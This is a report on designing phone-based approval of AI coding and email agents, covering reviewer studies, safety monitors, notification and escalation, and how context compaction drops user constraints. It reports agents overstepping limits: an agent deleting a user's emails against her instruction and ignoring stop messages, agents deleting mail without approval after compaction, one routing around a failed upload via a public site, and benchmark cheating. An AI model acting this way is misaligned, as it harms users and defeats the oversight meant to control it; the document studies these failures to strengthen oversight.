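| Bind the review to the exact action | The actual tool, file and recipient, taken from a trusted record |
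| Compose the consequence | One statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor |
| Keep every claim checkable | The two recorded events behind that statement, which the reviewer can open |

Binding also requires the system to check again if the details change after the review, so it involves enforcement as well as display. The screen shows the consequence but doesn't label it a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction.

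To test the design, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice trials, each person allowed or refused six harmless and six unsafe requests, for 960 decisions in all. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, with up to 12 steps before the request.

The main measure was the unsafe approval rate, the share of approvals among requests that people should have refused. The researchers also reported the legitimate approval rate, the share of harmless requests that people approved, to detect interfaces that simply made people refuse more requests.

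| Interface | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Action-grounded prompt | The description and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | Also the original restriction and all earlier events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
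| Consent ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from simply showing people the exact arguments, which cut unsafe approvals by almost 12 percentage points and added about seven seconds to each decision. Codeep's bug hid this information on the phone.

Whether the ledger's organisation helps is less certain. The log is the fair comparison because it contains the same facts. After adjustment for differences between tasks, the ledger's unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Comprehension was higher with the ledger, 81.7% against 76.7%, but that difference is uncertain too. The evidence that people decided faster with the ledger is slightly stronger, since the interval for that difference just excludes zero.

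The ledger's approach is still the better choice for a phone. It did at least as well as the log on most measures, and a log of a dozen events would take a lot of scrolling.

People using the ledger refused about one harmless request in seven, compared with one in twelve with the conventional prompt, and each mistaken refusal can stall an agent that was doing its job. They also took about 17 seconds longer per decision and found the work much more demanding. The extra time adds up to less than three minutes a day at ten requests, but nearly half an hour at a hundred. Few people will keep that up, so detailed requests only make sense once the rules have removed the routine ones.

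The ledger made no visible difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. That is about the ledger's average rate, so these cases may not have been unusually hard, and 30 decisions are too few to conclude much. But a single sentence probably can't convey that rows went from one file to a second and then into a third. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing these cases with a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

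Even with the screen at its best, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests when half the requests they saw were unsafe. Unsafe requests are much rarer at work, and the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment missed far more than a quarter.

The ledger also depends on a monitor that traces where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, this monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported six as unknown. When part of the event record was missing, it detected only 51 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69. Violations the monitor misses never appear in the consequence statement. A reassuring but incomplete statement might do more harm than a bare command, because the reviewer would have less reason to look further. Nobody has tested whether people notice a wrong summary. For now, the sensible course is to state any gap explicitly, for instance "The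 source of this file is unknown."

The monitor can also block actions itself. When it did, one of the test agents carried out unsafe effects in 6 of 120 attack runs, compared with 52 without the monitor. All the human reviewers did much worse than the monitor, though the settings differed. If a monitor can establish that an action breaks the user's instruction, the system should block the action and ask the person to review only the cases the monitor can't settle.

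### Reading on a small screen

The study doesn't report what device its volunteers used. A phone might undo some of the benefit, since a well-known study found that people understand less on a small screen. Around 2010, R.I. Singh and colleagues at the University of Alberta gave 50 people privacy policies with some words removed and asked them to fill the gaps. People scored 39.18% on a desktop-sized screen and 18.93% on a phone-sized one, according to a text on mobile usability from the publisher Peachpit. The text compares a small screen to a peephole because readers see less at once and have to remember more.

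That finding is now mostly outdated, but writers still cite it as proof that comprehension on a phone is 48% of that on a desktop. *Quantifying the Cost of Manual Navigation* (2026), a paper on magnified documents, repeats the figure alongside a later result that conflicts with it.

The later result comes from a 2016 study by the Nielsen Norman Group, a design consultancy, which had expected to confirm the old finding but couldn't. Ward's *A reason to reconsider students' mobile reading* reports that people understood articles of about 400 and 990 words equally well on phones and computers. Better screens and years of practice may explain the change. Information Today's *Reading mobile content* adds that each participant read half the articles on each device. It also reports that hard passages still took longer to read on the phone, while easy ones took about the same time.

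Some research is less favourable to phones. Behavioral Scientist's *Smartphones Make It Easier to Follow the News, but Harder to Comprehend* describes studies in which people remembered more facts from news stories read on a computer than on a phone, and the gap was larger a day later. *Reading on a smartphone affects sigh generation, brain activity, and comprehension* (Honma, Masaoka and colleagues, 2022) found that comprehension was lower on a smartphone than on paper among 34 people, but it did not compare phones with computer screens.

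A person can probably understand forty plain words on a phone as well as anywhere else. Dense material is riskier because it takes longer to read on a phone, and someone answering between other tasks may not give it that time. The memory research is also a reason to repeat the user's instruction in every request, since the person may have read or typed it on the same phone that morning.

A search of research preprints found no study in which people approve the same agent actions on a phone and at a desk. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which examines how people oversee a coding agent, used only a desktop interface. Claims that phone approval is as safe as desk approval, or less safe, are therefore extrapolations.

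### A layout for the phone

The layout below is also an extrapolation. Its content comes from the studies, but nobody has tested where the buttons should go. The ledger's screen shows the history beside the pending action, which needs more width than a phone has. A phone can show the conclusion in the first view and the supporting events after a tap.

For the invoice case, the first view could look like this:

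| Part of the first view | Text |
|---|---|
| What you allowed | "Summary totals only" to the external auditor |
| What will happen | Send `report.csv` to the external auditor from your work laptop |
| What came before | The agent built this file from raw invoice rows |
| Undo | Not possible once sent |
| Buttons | Refuse; Review the file |

The whole approval view should fit on the screen without scrolling, even for someone who has enlarged the text. It should name the machine, because the command alone doesn't show where it will run. The consequence should appear just above the buttons, so that the reader sees it before tapping "allow".

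Tapping a line opens its details. "What will happen" shows the complete command or message, with long lines wrapped and nothing cut off. "What came before" shows the two or three events that support the statement. The full log can sit one level deeper, since 42% of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey sometimes stop reading an agent's reasoning early or skip it because of time, fatigue or too much information. "Undo" explains the recovery method, such as the saved version that the program would restore.

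The buttons should go at the bottom, within reach of the thumb but far enough apart that a slip doesn't approve anything. A label that names the action, such as "Send the file", is better than "Allow", which looks the same on every request. For an easily reversed action, both choices can appear in the first view. For an irreversible action with external effects, the first view can offer only "Refuse" and "Review", with the approval button at the end of the review screen. People may still approve without reading that screen, but they can't approve from the lock screen by habit.

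"Always allow" doesn't belong on either screen, because it is hard to work out on a phone how broad the new rule would be. The system also shouldn't infer such a rule from a run of approvals. Salerno and colleagues found that people approve repeated requests because they are tired or running late, so the approvals may be weak evidence of what they want.

Refusals need design too. One interviewee had refused several of Codex's requests while debugging, after which the agent stopped asking and kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had tried to set. The refusal might have meant "don't read my password file" or "don't do anything that needs my password", and a single button can't distinguish the two. After someone taps "Refuse", the phone can offer a choice between rejecting this action and rejecting the whole approach.

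Talvinder also wants every refusal to offer an alternative, such as a narrower action or a corrected recipient. In the invoice case, the best button may well be "Send only the totals", because it gives the agent a usable instruction without the person having to type it. The agent would then need to prepare a new file and ask again, since nobody has seen that file yet.

### One command, rewritten

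Zhong and colleagues reproduce a real prompt from Codex. The user had asked the agent to replace "hello" with "replaced" in a file called `foo`, one folder above the project. Codex asked for permission to run the following command, in which dots replace the error message and the search terms:

```
set -e; if [ ! -f ../foo ]; then ...; fi; sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo; rg -n ... || true
```

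The full command is about 160 characters long, which would fill several lines on a phone. The first part stops the command if the file is missing, and the last part searches the file to show the result. Only the middle part, `sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo`, changes anything, and a skimming reader is least likely to notice it there. The prompt also included an option to allow future `sed -i` commands without asking, though `sed -i` can rewrite any file the user can edit.

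The same request could read as follows:

> You asked: replace "hello" with "replaced" in ../foo
>
> Change 1 line in /home/user/foo on your laptop. This file is outside the project folder.
>
> Line 1: hello → replaced
>
> Undo: yes, from a copy saved before the change.
>
> Refuse | Change the file
>
> Show the full command

The rewritten version gives the full path because someone who can't see which folder the agent is in can't tell where `../foo` points. It also includes the reason for the request, which is that the file is outside the project. `sed -i`, as written here, doesn't keep a copy of the old file, so the program has to save one before it can truthfully promise an undo.

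The preview shows what the change does to this particular file. If the file had contained the word "Othello", the command would have turned it into "Otreplaced". Few people would foresee that from the command, but they would see it at once in the preview.

The program should generate the preview itself instead of letting the agent write it. It can apply the change to a copy of the file and compare the two versions, or use a filesystem that holds changes back. A narrow rule could then let the change run without sending a request to the phone, because the user named the file, the change matches the instruction, and a saved copy makes it reversible.

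An approval request can't accurately summarise `python3 setup.py` from the command alone. The program can run the script in a sandbox with no secrets or network access and report which files changed, but a script that needs the network will fail there. An accurate request would then read "Run a script whose effects are unknown", and most people should refuse that on a phone.

### Deferring to a larger screen

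The phone shouldn't offer approval when a computer would show the person something useful that the phone can't. High stakes alone aren't a reason to require a computer. Sending an email to a customer is irreversible, but if the email is four sentences long, the person can read all of it on a phone and decide as well there as at a desk.

A 300-line database change is different, as is a contract that the person has to compare with last month's version. Both require reading across several places at once, which the research on hard passages suggests will be slower on a phone. The interface should also defer the decision when a consequence depends on a chain of several files, because a one-sentence summary brought no measurable gain in such cases. It should do the same when the program can't determine what an irreversible action will do, since the person may need to open the script or ask a colleague.

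If the four items don't fit in the first view without leaving out something that could change the answer, the request is too big for the phone. Shortening the text until it fits would only hide the problem.

In these cases, the phone can replace the approval button with "Decide at my computer" and give the reason, such as "This changes 14 files." The request stays open, and the agent does other work if it can. On the computer, the request should open with the relevant files beside it. "Refuse" and "Stop the session" should still work on the phone, because someone who sees that an agent is about to send the wrong file doesn't need a larger screen to refuse.

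Deferring a request leaves the agent idle, which is the problem remote approval was meant to solve. If this happens often, people will look for ways to avoid the wait, as many already do by turning off permission checks. A team that sees the same kind of request deferred every day should try to settle it earlier, in the plan or in a narrow rule, or have the agent split the work into pieces small enough to judge on a phone.

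## Reaching the person and handling silence

A clear request is useless if nobody sees it. In *How I Built a Mobile Approval System for Claude Code*, Aoki describes fetching a coffee and returning to find that the agent had been idle for 15 minutes. Whoever sets up remote approval has to plan how a request will reach the person and what the agent will do if it doesn't.

Suppose an agent preparing a release asks at 14:00 to add a column to the live customer database. The program that holds the request can go through six steps:

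1. Decide whether to interrupt. The release is due today and the agent has nothing else to do, so the request can't wait for the person's next look at their list.
2. Choose the device. The person locked their laptop at 13:40, so the request goes to their phone.
3. Send one notification, which names the action and opens the full request.
4. Remind the person at 14:10, replacing the first notification.
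5. Escalate at 14:30 to a named colleague who is on call for the database.
6. Apply the stated default at 15:00. The program refuses the change and tells the agent that nobody answered.

The times are examples, but someone should set the actual ones before the agent starts. The request should also state the default, so that a person who opens it at 14:50 knows what will happen at 15:00.

### What eighteen requests an hour cost

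Someone who supervises six agents, each making three requests an hour, has 18 decisions to make every hour. The median decision took 33 seconds on the consequence-based screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, so 18 decisions would take about ten minutes. The true total is probably higher, because a few slow decisions can pull the average well above the median. A plain prompt would halve the time, but the supervisor would approve more unsafe requests.

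Requests take up only ten minutes of the hour, but one arrives every three minutes and 20 seconds on average, which splits the remaining 50 minutes into pieces that average less than three minutes.

Estimates of how long developers take to recover from an interruption are less reliable than their popularity suggests. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes for bug fixes and 30 to 60 minutes for architecture and security work. ShiftMag's *Do not Interrupt Developers, Study Says* gives 10 to 15 minutes to resume editing and 30 to 45 to recover the full context, but credits a different study, *Breaking the Flow* by Ma, Huang and Leach. In that experiment, 20 people wrote, read and reviewed code while the researchers interrupted them in six ways, some in person and some on screen. *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration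 and Productivity?* (2025) summarises the results more cautiously, reporting that some on-screen interruptions significantly increased the time people needed to understand code and that interruptions while writing code caused the most stress.

Multiplying even the low figure of ten minutes by 18 gives an impossible three hours of recovery per hour. But if ten minutes is roughly right, someone who answers every request as it arrives never gets back to demanding work of their own and is effectively a full-time supervisor.

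Turning off notifications doesn't solve this, because people then interrupt themselves to check on the agent. *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (2018) examined 4,910 tasks by 17 developers and surveyed 132 professionals. According to *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, the 2018 study found that self-interruptions can be more disruptive than external ones.

People often check on an agent while it works. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company. The users found waits hard to predict, and one said that a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent at work, and 11 switched to other work while they waited. One regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it. A reliable notification would let people stop watching.

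### What hospitals learned from alarms

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units for 31 days. The units treated 461 patients in that time and had 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Four nurse scientists then compared 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms with the recorded signals and judged 88.8% of the alarms false.

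Many of the true alarms were no more useful. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. An accurate alert can therefore still not be worth an interruption. Drew and colleagues also recommend that monitors announce atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can persist, only when it starts and stops. The user of a blocked agent likewise needs an alert when the agent stops, but not every time it retries.

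People seem to respond more slowly when alarms are frequent, although the evidence is mixed. Bonafide (2015) found that nurses' responses slowed as the number of needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours rose from fewer than 30, to 30 to 79, to 80 or more. Other research found no such link over two hours, but found that nurses responded more slowly later in a shift.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals over two months. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and the less severe ones after 132 seconds. One more second of delay went with 4.8 additional alarms per hour for the less severe alarms and 128 for the most severe. Severity mattered far more than volume, though less severe alarms can fall silent on their own, which may explain part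 of the gap. The result supports using a distinct signal for the few requests that can't wait.

People also turn alarms off. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a literature review, cites a study in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Users of coding agents can similarly turn off approval prompts by letting every action run. Zhong and colleagues write that users who keep the prompts on may get hundreds in a session.

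The comparison is limited because a missed alarm can endanger a patient, whereas a missed approval request only leaves an agent idle, as long as the system doesn't treat silence as permission.

### Push, batch or list

A push notification makes sense if the person has to act and waiting until they next look would cause a real loss. Other requests can arrive together at intervals, and updates that need no answer belong in a list the person opens when they like.

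| Event | Notification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A live service is failing and the repair needs approval | Push at once, with its own sound | The harm grows with delay |
| The only agent running has stopped | Push at once | No work continues until the person answers |
| The host has gone offline during a task | Push at once, from the vendor's servers | A sleeping laptop can't send an alert |
| One of six agents has stopped | Batch | The other five are still working |
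| An agent has drafted a customer email and has other work | Batch | The email can wait an hour |
| A task has finished | List, or push if the person asked for one | The result will keep |
| An automated reviewer blocked an action and the agent found a permitted alternative | List | The person has nothing to decide |

Some users want more push notifications. In *Codex approval requests should trigger mobile push notifications*, HanakoAbsed argues that every approval request should trigger a high-priority notification because it blocks the agent. That works for one agent, but with six it produces the 18 interruptions an hour, and an urgent request gets the same alert as the rest.

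However, batching makes agents wait. If the supervisor of six agents receives a batch of requests every 20 minutes, interruptions fall from 18 an hour to three, but each request waits about ten minutes on average. An agent that works for 20 minutes between requests and does nothing while it waits would be idle about a third of the time. Shortening the interval or giving the agent a second task reduces this idle time.

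When a request arrives also matters. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* cites a study of 65 people in which a coding assistant that adapted to what the programmer was doing had a 90% preference rate, compared with 47% for one that was always present. Those assistants offered suggestions instead of asking for approval, but a batch of approval requests could also wait until the person closes a file or leaves a meeting.

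Batching can also turn several related actions into one decision. Wang and colleagues cite IsolateGPT, a research system that does this to reduce prompts while keeping each action visible. A single "approve" for five package installations is reasonable if the person can see all five. If one of the five actions deletes a folder instead, it needs its own request.

At the extreme, the person confirms everything once, at the end. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) called this the dominant strategy among agent products of the time. It suits reversible work, such as edits on a separate branch, but not sending email, because the message will have arrived before the person reviews it.

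### Getting through to the phone

Claude Code has two notification switches. "Push when actions required" covers permission prompts and questions, while "Push when Claude decides" covers messages the agent chooses to send, such as when a long task finishes. A user can therefore keep the requests that block work and turn off the rest. They can also ask for a particular alert in the prompt, such as "notify me when the tests finish". There are no settings for individual kinds of event, so a user can't mute questions but keep permission prompts. Happier's *How to approve Claude permissions from your phone*, a guide to a companion app, describes separate notifications for permission requests, with "Allow" and "Deny", and for questions, with "Answer".

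Claude Code sends no push notifications while the user is typing in the connected terminal or has it in focus, because the user can already see what the notification would report. To also suppress pushes while working in another window, users can set up a marker file that exists only while the screen is unlocked. Claude Code skips pushes as long as it finds the file. However, someone who walks away without locking the screen gets no pushes until it locks itself. It would be safer to send the request to the phone if nobody answers at the computer within a minute or two.

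Anthropic warns that Focus modes and notification summaries on an iPhone can suppress or delay push notifications, and that aggressive battery saving on Android can delay them. So sending a push notification is poor evidence that anyone saw it.

According to OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, Codex sends a notification when a task finishes or needs attention. But on the company's forum, HanakoAbsed found approval requests easy to miss and worried that people would think a blocked agent was still working. In another thread, *Push Notifications for Permission Requests During Remote Sessions*, koenigpatrick asked for a push notification that opens the approval screen directly. The replies gave no date, though one participant in HanakoAbsed's thread believed the team had confirmed the feature. Two complaints don't show how often notifications fail, and "needs attention" may not have covered every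 approval.

A user can check in a minute whether notifications reach their phone by triggering a harmless request before leaving the desk. Aoki's installer automatically sends a test notification. In Claude Code, the settings screen shows "No mobile registered" if there is no phone to notify.

A notification has room for little more than the action, the machine and whether the agent has stopped. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide for companies that build agents, recommends storing the full context before sending the notification and showing that context in the signed-in interface where the reviewer decides. Keeping the details there also keeps customer names and file contents off the lock screen.

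### Reminders and a second person

Reminders help people who missed a request while driving or in a meeting, but they can also become a distraction. Little Bear Apps' *Interactive approval*, the documentation for a tool that sends Claude Code's requests to a phone, describes repeating requests from background agents after ten minutes and then every 30 minutes. Each copy replaces the last, and the request disappears once the person answers. But a request left open through an eight-hour night would generate 16 reminders, and few people want build notifications in the middle of the night. Two reminders are probably enough before the system tries someone else or applies the default.

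Aoki's tool times out sooner. If no answer comes from the phone within 90 seconds, it returns the question to the terminal without granting anything. The short window makes sense for someone in the next room, but a person who takes out their phone after two minutes is too late. No program is listening for their tap by then, and they may believe that the agent has resumed. The phone should show that the request has expired.

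In a company, the next step when a reviewer doesn't answer is to ask a second reviewer. AWS describes automating this with a workflow that pauses and issues a token, which an approval application returns with the reviewer's answer. If no answer comes within the time limit, the workflow notifies a second reviewer or a manager, or applies a safe default, typically blocking the action. The deadline has to survive a restart, so the system must store it outside the agent's session.

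The second reviewer should be one named person. In the Swedish emergency departments, no one person was responsible for the central monitors, and almost all of the 20 staff interviewed thought that the whole team shared the responsibility. A physician said that an alarm could keep beeping while each person assumed that it was someone else's problem. If a request is posted to a channel of 12 engineers, each of them may also assume that someone else will handle it.

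### When nobody answers

After the reminders, the system has four reasonable responses to silence.

| Response | When it is right | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | Only this person can answer, and delay does little harm | They forget, and the task never finishes |
| Refuse | The moment for the action has passed, or the request is out of date | The agent looks for a way around the refusal |
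| Continue with safe work | The agent has permitted tasks that don't depend on the answer | It starts to assume what the answer will be |
| Hand over | Delay does harm, and a colleague has the authority and knowledge to decide | The colleague doesn't know what the user meant |

Claude Code keeps its permission prompts and questions open until someone answers them, while AWS lists indefinite stalls as a bad practice. The approaches differ mainly because they are meant for different settings. A programmer working alone has nobody to escalate to and can safely leave a request open overnight. But in a company, an invoice run could wait two weeks for someone on holiday. Waiting can also fail for technical reasons. On one AWS service, a program that blocks its own health checks while waiting for a reviewer loses its session after 15 minutes.

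Some other dialogs in Claude Code do expire, such as the prompt to pick a different model when a safety refusal has stopped the current one. If such a dialog goes to a remote device and nobody responds within five minutes (a limit the user can change), Claude Code closes it and proceeds with the option that takes no action. A request to spend usage credits on Anthropic's Fable model appears only on the machine where the session runs. If nobody at the terminal answers before the prompt closes, the turn ends without spending the credits. A person with only a phone would see the work stop and might not know why.

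If the system refuses a request because nobody answered in time, it should give the agent that reason. An agent told that the user said no might abandon a good approach instead of asking again later. Whichever reason it gets, the agent may look for another route, as one did at Anthropic when it turned to a public code-sharing site after an upload failed. Until someone answers, it should therefore work only on separate tasks that the rules already permit, such as writing tests for another feature.

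Handing a question to a colleague works best when it is about shared facts. The colleague on call can judge, for example, whether the database can take a new column at 14:30. Questions about what the user meant have to wait for the user, such as whether "clean up the old accounts" included the one belonging to the user's mother.

Systems can also treat silence as approval, and simple arithmetic can make this look sensible. Suppose waiting until morning would lose eight hours, and a wrong action would take 40 hours to repair. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of permission requests. If this request were an average one, going ahead would lose 1.2 hours on average (3% of 40), compared with eight hours for waiting.

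The 40-hour figure doesn't apply to irreversible actions, because no amount of work will recall an email or restore a file that has no copy. The 3% is also misleading because it covers all requests, including routine ones that good rules would remove. The remaining requests are more likely to deserve a refusal. Also, the agent does the waiting, while people do the repairs.

Silence is weak evidence of agreement. The person may be asleep, their phone may have held back the notification, or they may have read the request and felt unsure. A program can't distinguish these cases from one where the person read the request and had no objection. Treating silence as consent also makes the outcome depend on when the agent asks, so an agent following instructions planted in a web page could get a bad request through by asking at three in the morning.

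For reversible actions, treating silence as permission is defensible if the person agreed to it beforehand. The cancellation countdown that Yan suggests works this way. A push notification may arrive after the countdown has ended, so the undo button should still work the next day.

Waiting for approval wastes the agent's time, but much of the waste is avoidable without guessing whether the user would consent. If the agent knows it will need three packages, it can ask for all three before the user goes to lunch. It can write and check a customer email overnight, leaving only the sending for the morning. If a delay would do serious harm, the user can approve a narrow response in advance or name a colleague to decide. If the user has done neither and the action is irreversible, the agent should leave it undone until someone answers, even if that takes all weekend.

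## Why a terminal session is a poor record of what is pending

A question left open over a weekend usually exists in up to three places: the text on the terminal, the conversation the model works from, and the memory of the person who started the job. People tend to call all three "the session", but each can lose a pending item while the other two look fine.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to prepare a database change and adds, "Don't touch the billing tables." The agent answers that it will rerun the slow tests before merging. Half an hour later, it asks for permission to install a package. The programmer now has to decide about the package, the agent still has to rerun the tests, and the ban on changing the billing tables still applies.

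### What the terminal loses

A terminal shows output in the order it arrives, and each new line pushes the older ones up. The package question is easy to find while it is the last thing on the screen. The promise about the slow tests looks like any other line of output and scrolls out of sight within minutes.

Running several sessions at once makes this worse. In *Running 9 AI Coding Agents at Once*, forketyfork describes four Claude Code sessions in four terminal tabs that look the same whether the agent is busy, has finished or needs approval. More than once, the developer discovered at the end of the day that a forgotten agent had been waiting for hours. Desktop notifications came and went unpredictably, and a second monitor reserved for the agents didn't help either.

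The developer built a new terminal, Architect, which shows every session in a grid and makes a cell glow when its agent is waiting. This lets the developer find the blocked agent, provided the agent sends a signal when it stops. At the time, Codex sent none for permission requests. The glow also shows only the current state, so an agent that said it would run the slow tests but didn't looks the same as one that ran them.

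The phone's copy is also incomplete, because it lacks the earlier messages of any conversation the user switches to with `/resume`. Anything the user types on the phone still goes to the conversation open at the terminal. Someone who switched before leaving the desk could type "yes, go ahead" about the database and send it to an agent that is rewriting the billing code.

A pending request also depends on a running program, which holds the action back and must still be running to receive the answer. Anthropic documents several ways the program can exit in Claude Code's server mode, where one process serves several remote sessions. If the computer is awake but can't reach the network, the process exits after about ten minutes. If the user stops it with Ctrl+C, its sessions stop responding on the phone. Running the command again in the same folder within about four hours normally brings them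 back. Someone who stops the server at 18:00 and restarts it at 23:00 to answer the package question will get a new session.

An ordinary interactive session is more robust because it keeps trying to reconnect for as long as the outage lasts, and the user can reopen the saved conversation after closing it. According to Anthropic, the restored conversation includes the messages, the tool calls and their results. Reopening the session doesn't restart a background job that died with its process. The agent only gets a note about the unfinished work, which it reads when the user next writes to it. Anthropic's list of what a resumed session restores doesn't include unanswered permission requests.

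Claude Code also doesn't rerun a tool call that was in progress when the process died. That is sensible, since running it twice could do harm, but it means the session may not show whether the call succeeded. If someone approves `git push` and the laptop crashes a second later, the conversation shows the call but no result, and only the shared repository can show whether the push went through.

### What the agent loses

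A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens (pieces of words). A long job produces more text than fits. When the window is nearly full, the program running the agent has a model summarise the conversation, then replaces the original with the summary and continues. This is called context compaction. If the summary leaves out the instruction about the billing tables, the next call to the model doesn't include it, and the agent has no other memory of it.

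After a compaction, Claude Code automatically reloads the project's main instruction file and rereads up to five of the files the agent worked on, according to Anthropic. It doesn't automatically reload rules that apply only to certain folders or file types, which are summarized with the rest of the session. An instruction the person typed into the chat remains available to the agent only if the summary repeats it.

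Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how often compaction loses constraints set by users. They used a model to extract 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction in 44 real Claude Code sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what to leave alone.

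That pattern is a problem for approvals because "ask me first" and "don't touch the billing tables" belong to the two groups that fare worst. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, whereas a constraint is needed only to continue it correctly. A feature requirement also leaves traces in the code, where the agent can find it again, but a ban on editing a file usually leaves none.

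Each further compaction starts from the previous summary, so losses add up. In a benchmark where agents rebuild an existing program under three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted 0.92 rules on average and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the models were instructed to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Both models are several releases old, and newer ones may do better.

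In those runs, the cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why it started. The best-known case where a lost instruction probably caused the damage involves an inbox.

### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to," but the agent began deleting messages.

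Willison (2026) preserved her posts from 23 February and described her screenshot of the chat. At 18:00 she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capitals, while it kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to the Mac mini. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she stopped the agent there by killing the processes, and that she lost hundreds of emails.

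Yue blamed compaction. She said the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger a compaction, which lost her instruction. When someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find, might have missed one, and hadn't figured that part out. She also called it a "rookie mistake". She was well placed to diagnose the problem, but no outsider has published a check of the agent's logs.

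*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the explanation is plausible. The researchers gave an agent built on a small open model, gpt-oss-120b, a mailbox and much the same instruction, and compacted the conversation at 100,000 tokens. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted email without approval in 30 of them. In one of these, the summary had recorded a request for suggestions as a job to delete promotional mail and spam.

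| After compaction | Sessions | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|---|
| The summary kept the instruction | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| The summary lost the instruction | 75 | 28 (37%) |

The comparison fits Yue's account well but can't prove it, since her agent, model and mailbox were different. Keeping the instruction also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. When the researchers repeated it in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 of the 100 sessions.

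In broader tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average, far below the 81% from real coding sessions, but the two figures measure different things. Wang, Zhang and colleagues mostly used smaller models and planted a single instruction, usually at the start of a long, largely unrelated conversation. Salle and colleagues counted everything users had asked for, including features. For someone using a current coding product, a loss of about a third is probably a better estimate for instructions like Yue's.

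Marking an instruction as important made it more likely to survive compaction, but no combination of wording tested had a survival rate above 38.3%. Keeping the instructions outside the summary worked much better. Over 90% of constraints survived when a small model read only the user's messages, copied any constraints into a separate list and added that list back after each compaction.

Even a perfect list contains only plain-language instructions, which nothing enforces, and Yan draws the same lesson from the inbox case. OpenClaw reportedly told Yue that it had since saved a hard rule to its memory, but nothing enforces that rule either. For an action that must not run, Anthropic recommends a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before the tool call and that can block the call regardless of the model's output.

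Yue didn't explain in her posts why her stop messages failed. Typing "stop" into a chat sends a message to the model, and she finally stopped the agent by killing the program. A stop button on a phone should also kill the program, so that it works however the model responds.

### What the person forgets

The third memory is the operator's. Psychologists distinguish remembering facts from prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. The programmer may know that the agent asked about a package and still not think of it when they could answer.

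Much of the laboratory work follows a design from Einstein and McDaniel's *Normal Aging and Prospective Memory* (1990). People work on a demanding task and have to press a key whenever a particular word appears. Nobody prompts them, so they have to notice the word and recall what it means while busy with the task. An intention tied to a time, such as approving a release before 17:00, is harder in one respect, because there may be nothing to notice.

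According to Altmann and Trafton's *Memory for Goals* (2002), the goal of a task that someone has put aside fades with time and competes with newer goals, and the person gets back to it mainly through cues in their surroundings that they associate with it. Identical terminal tabs offer hardly any such cues. A phone notification is a good cue, but only when it arrives. If someone reads it on the stairs, decides to answer at their desk and then meets a colleague, the notification is no longer there to remind them.

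Coming back to a task also takes time. Parnin and Rugaber analysed 10,000 recorded sessions of 86 programmers for *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (2011). The programmers resumed editing within a minute in only about one session in ten. Most first looked around in other parts of the code. They were returning to their own work, so resuming is presumably slower for someone supervising an agent, who may never have read the work they return to.

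None of this research involved AI agents, so it doesn't show how many approvals people forget, but it does suggest where to expect trouble. In *Your AI coding agents need a manager* (Osmani, 2026), a software engineer describes keeping four or five agents in the background and working closely with another three to five. If each agent has one open question and one promise, the operator has 14 to 20 things to remember, and many of them have the same cue, which is that an agent has finished its tests.

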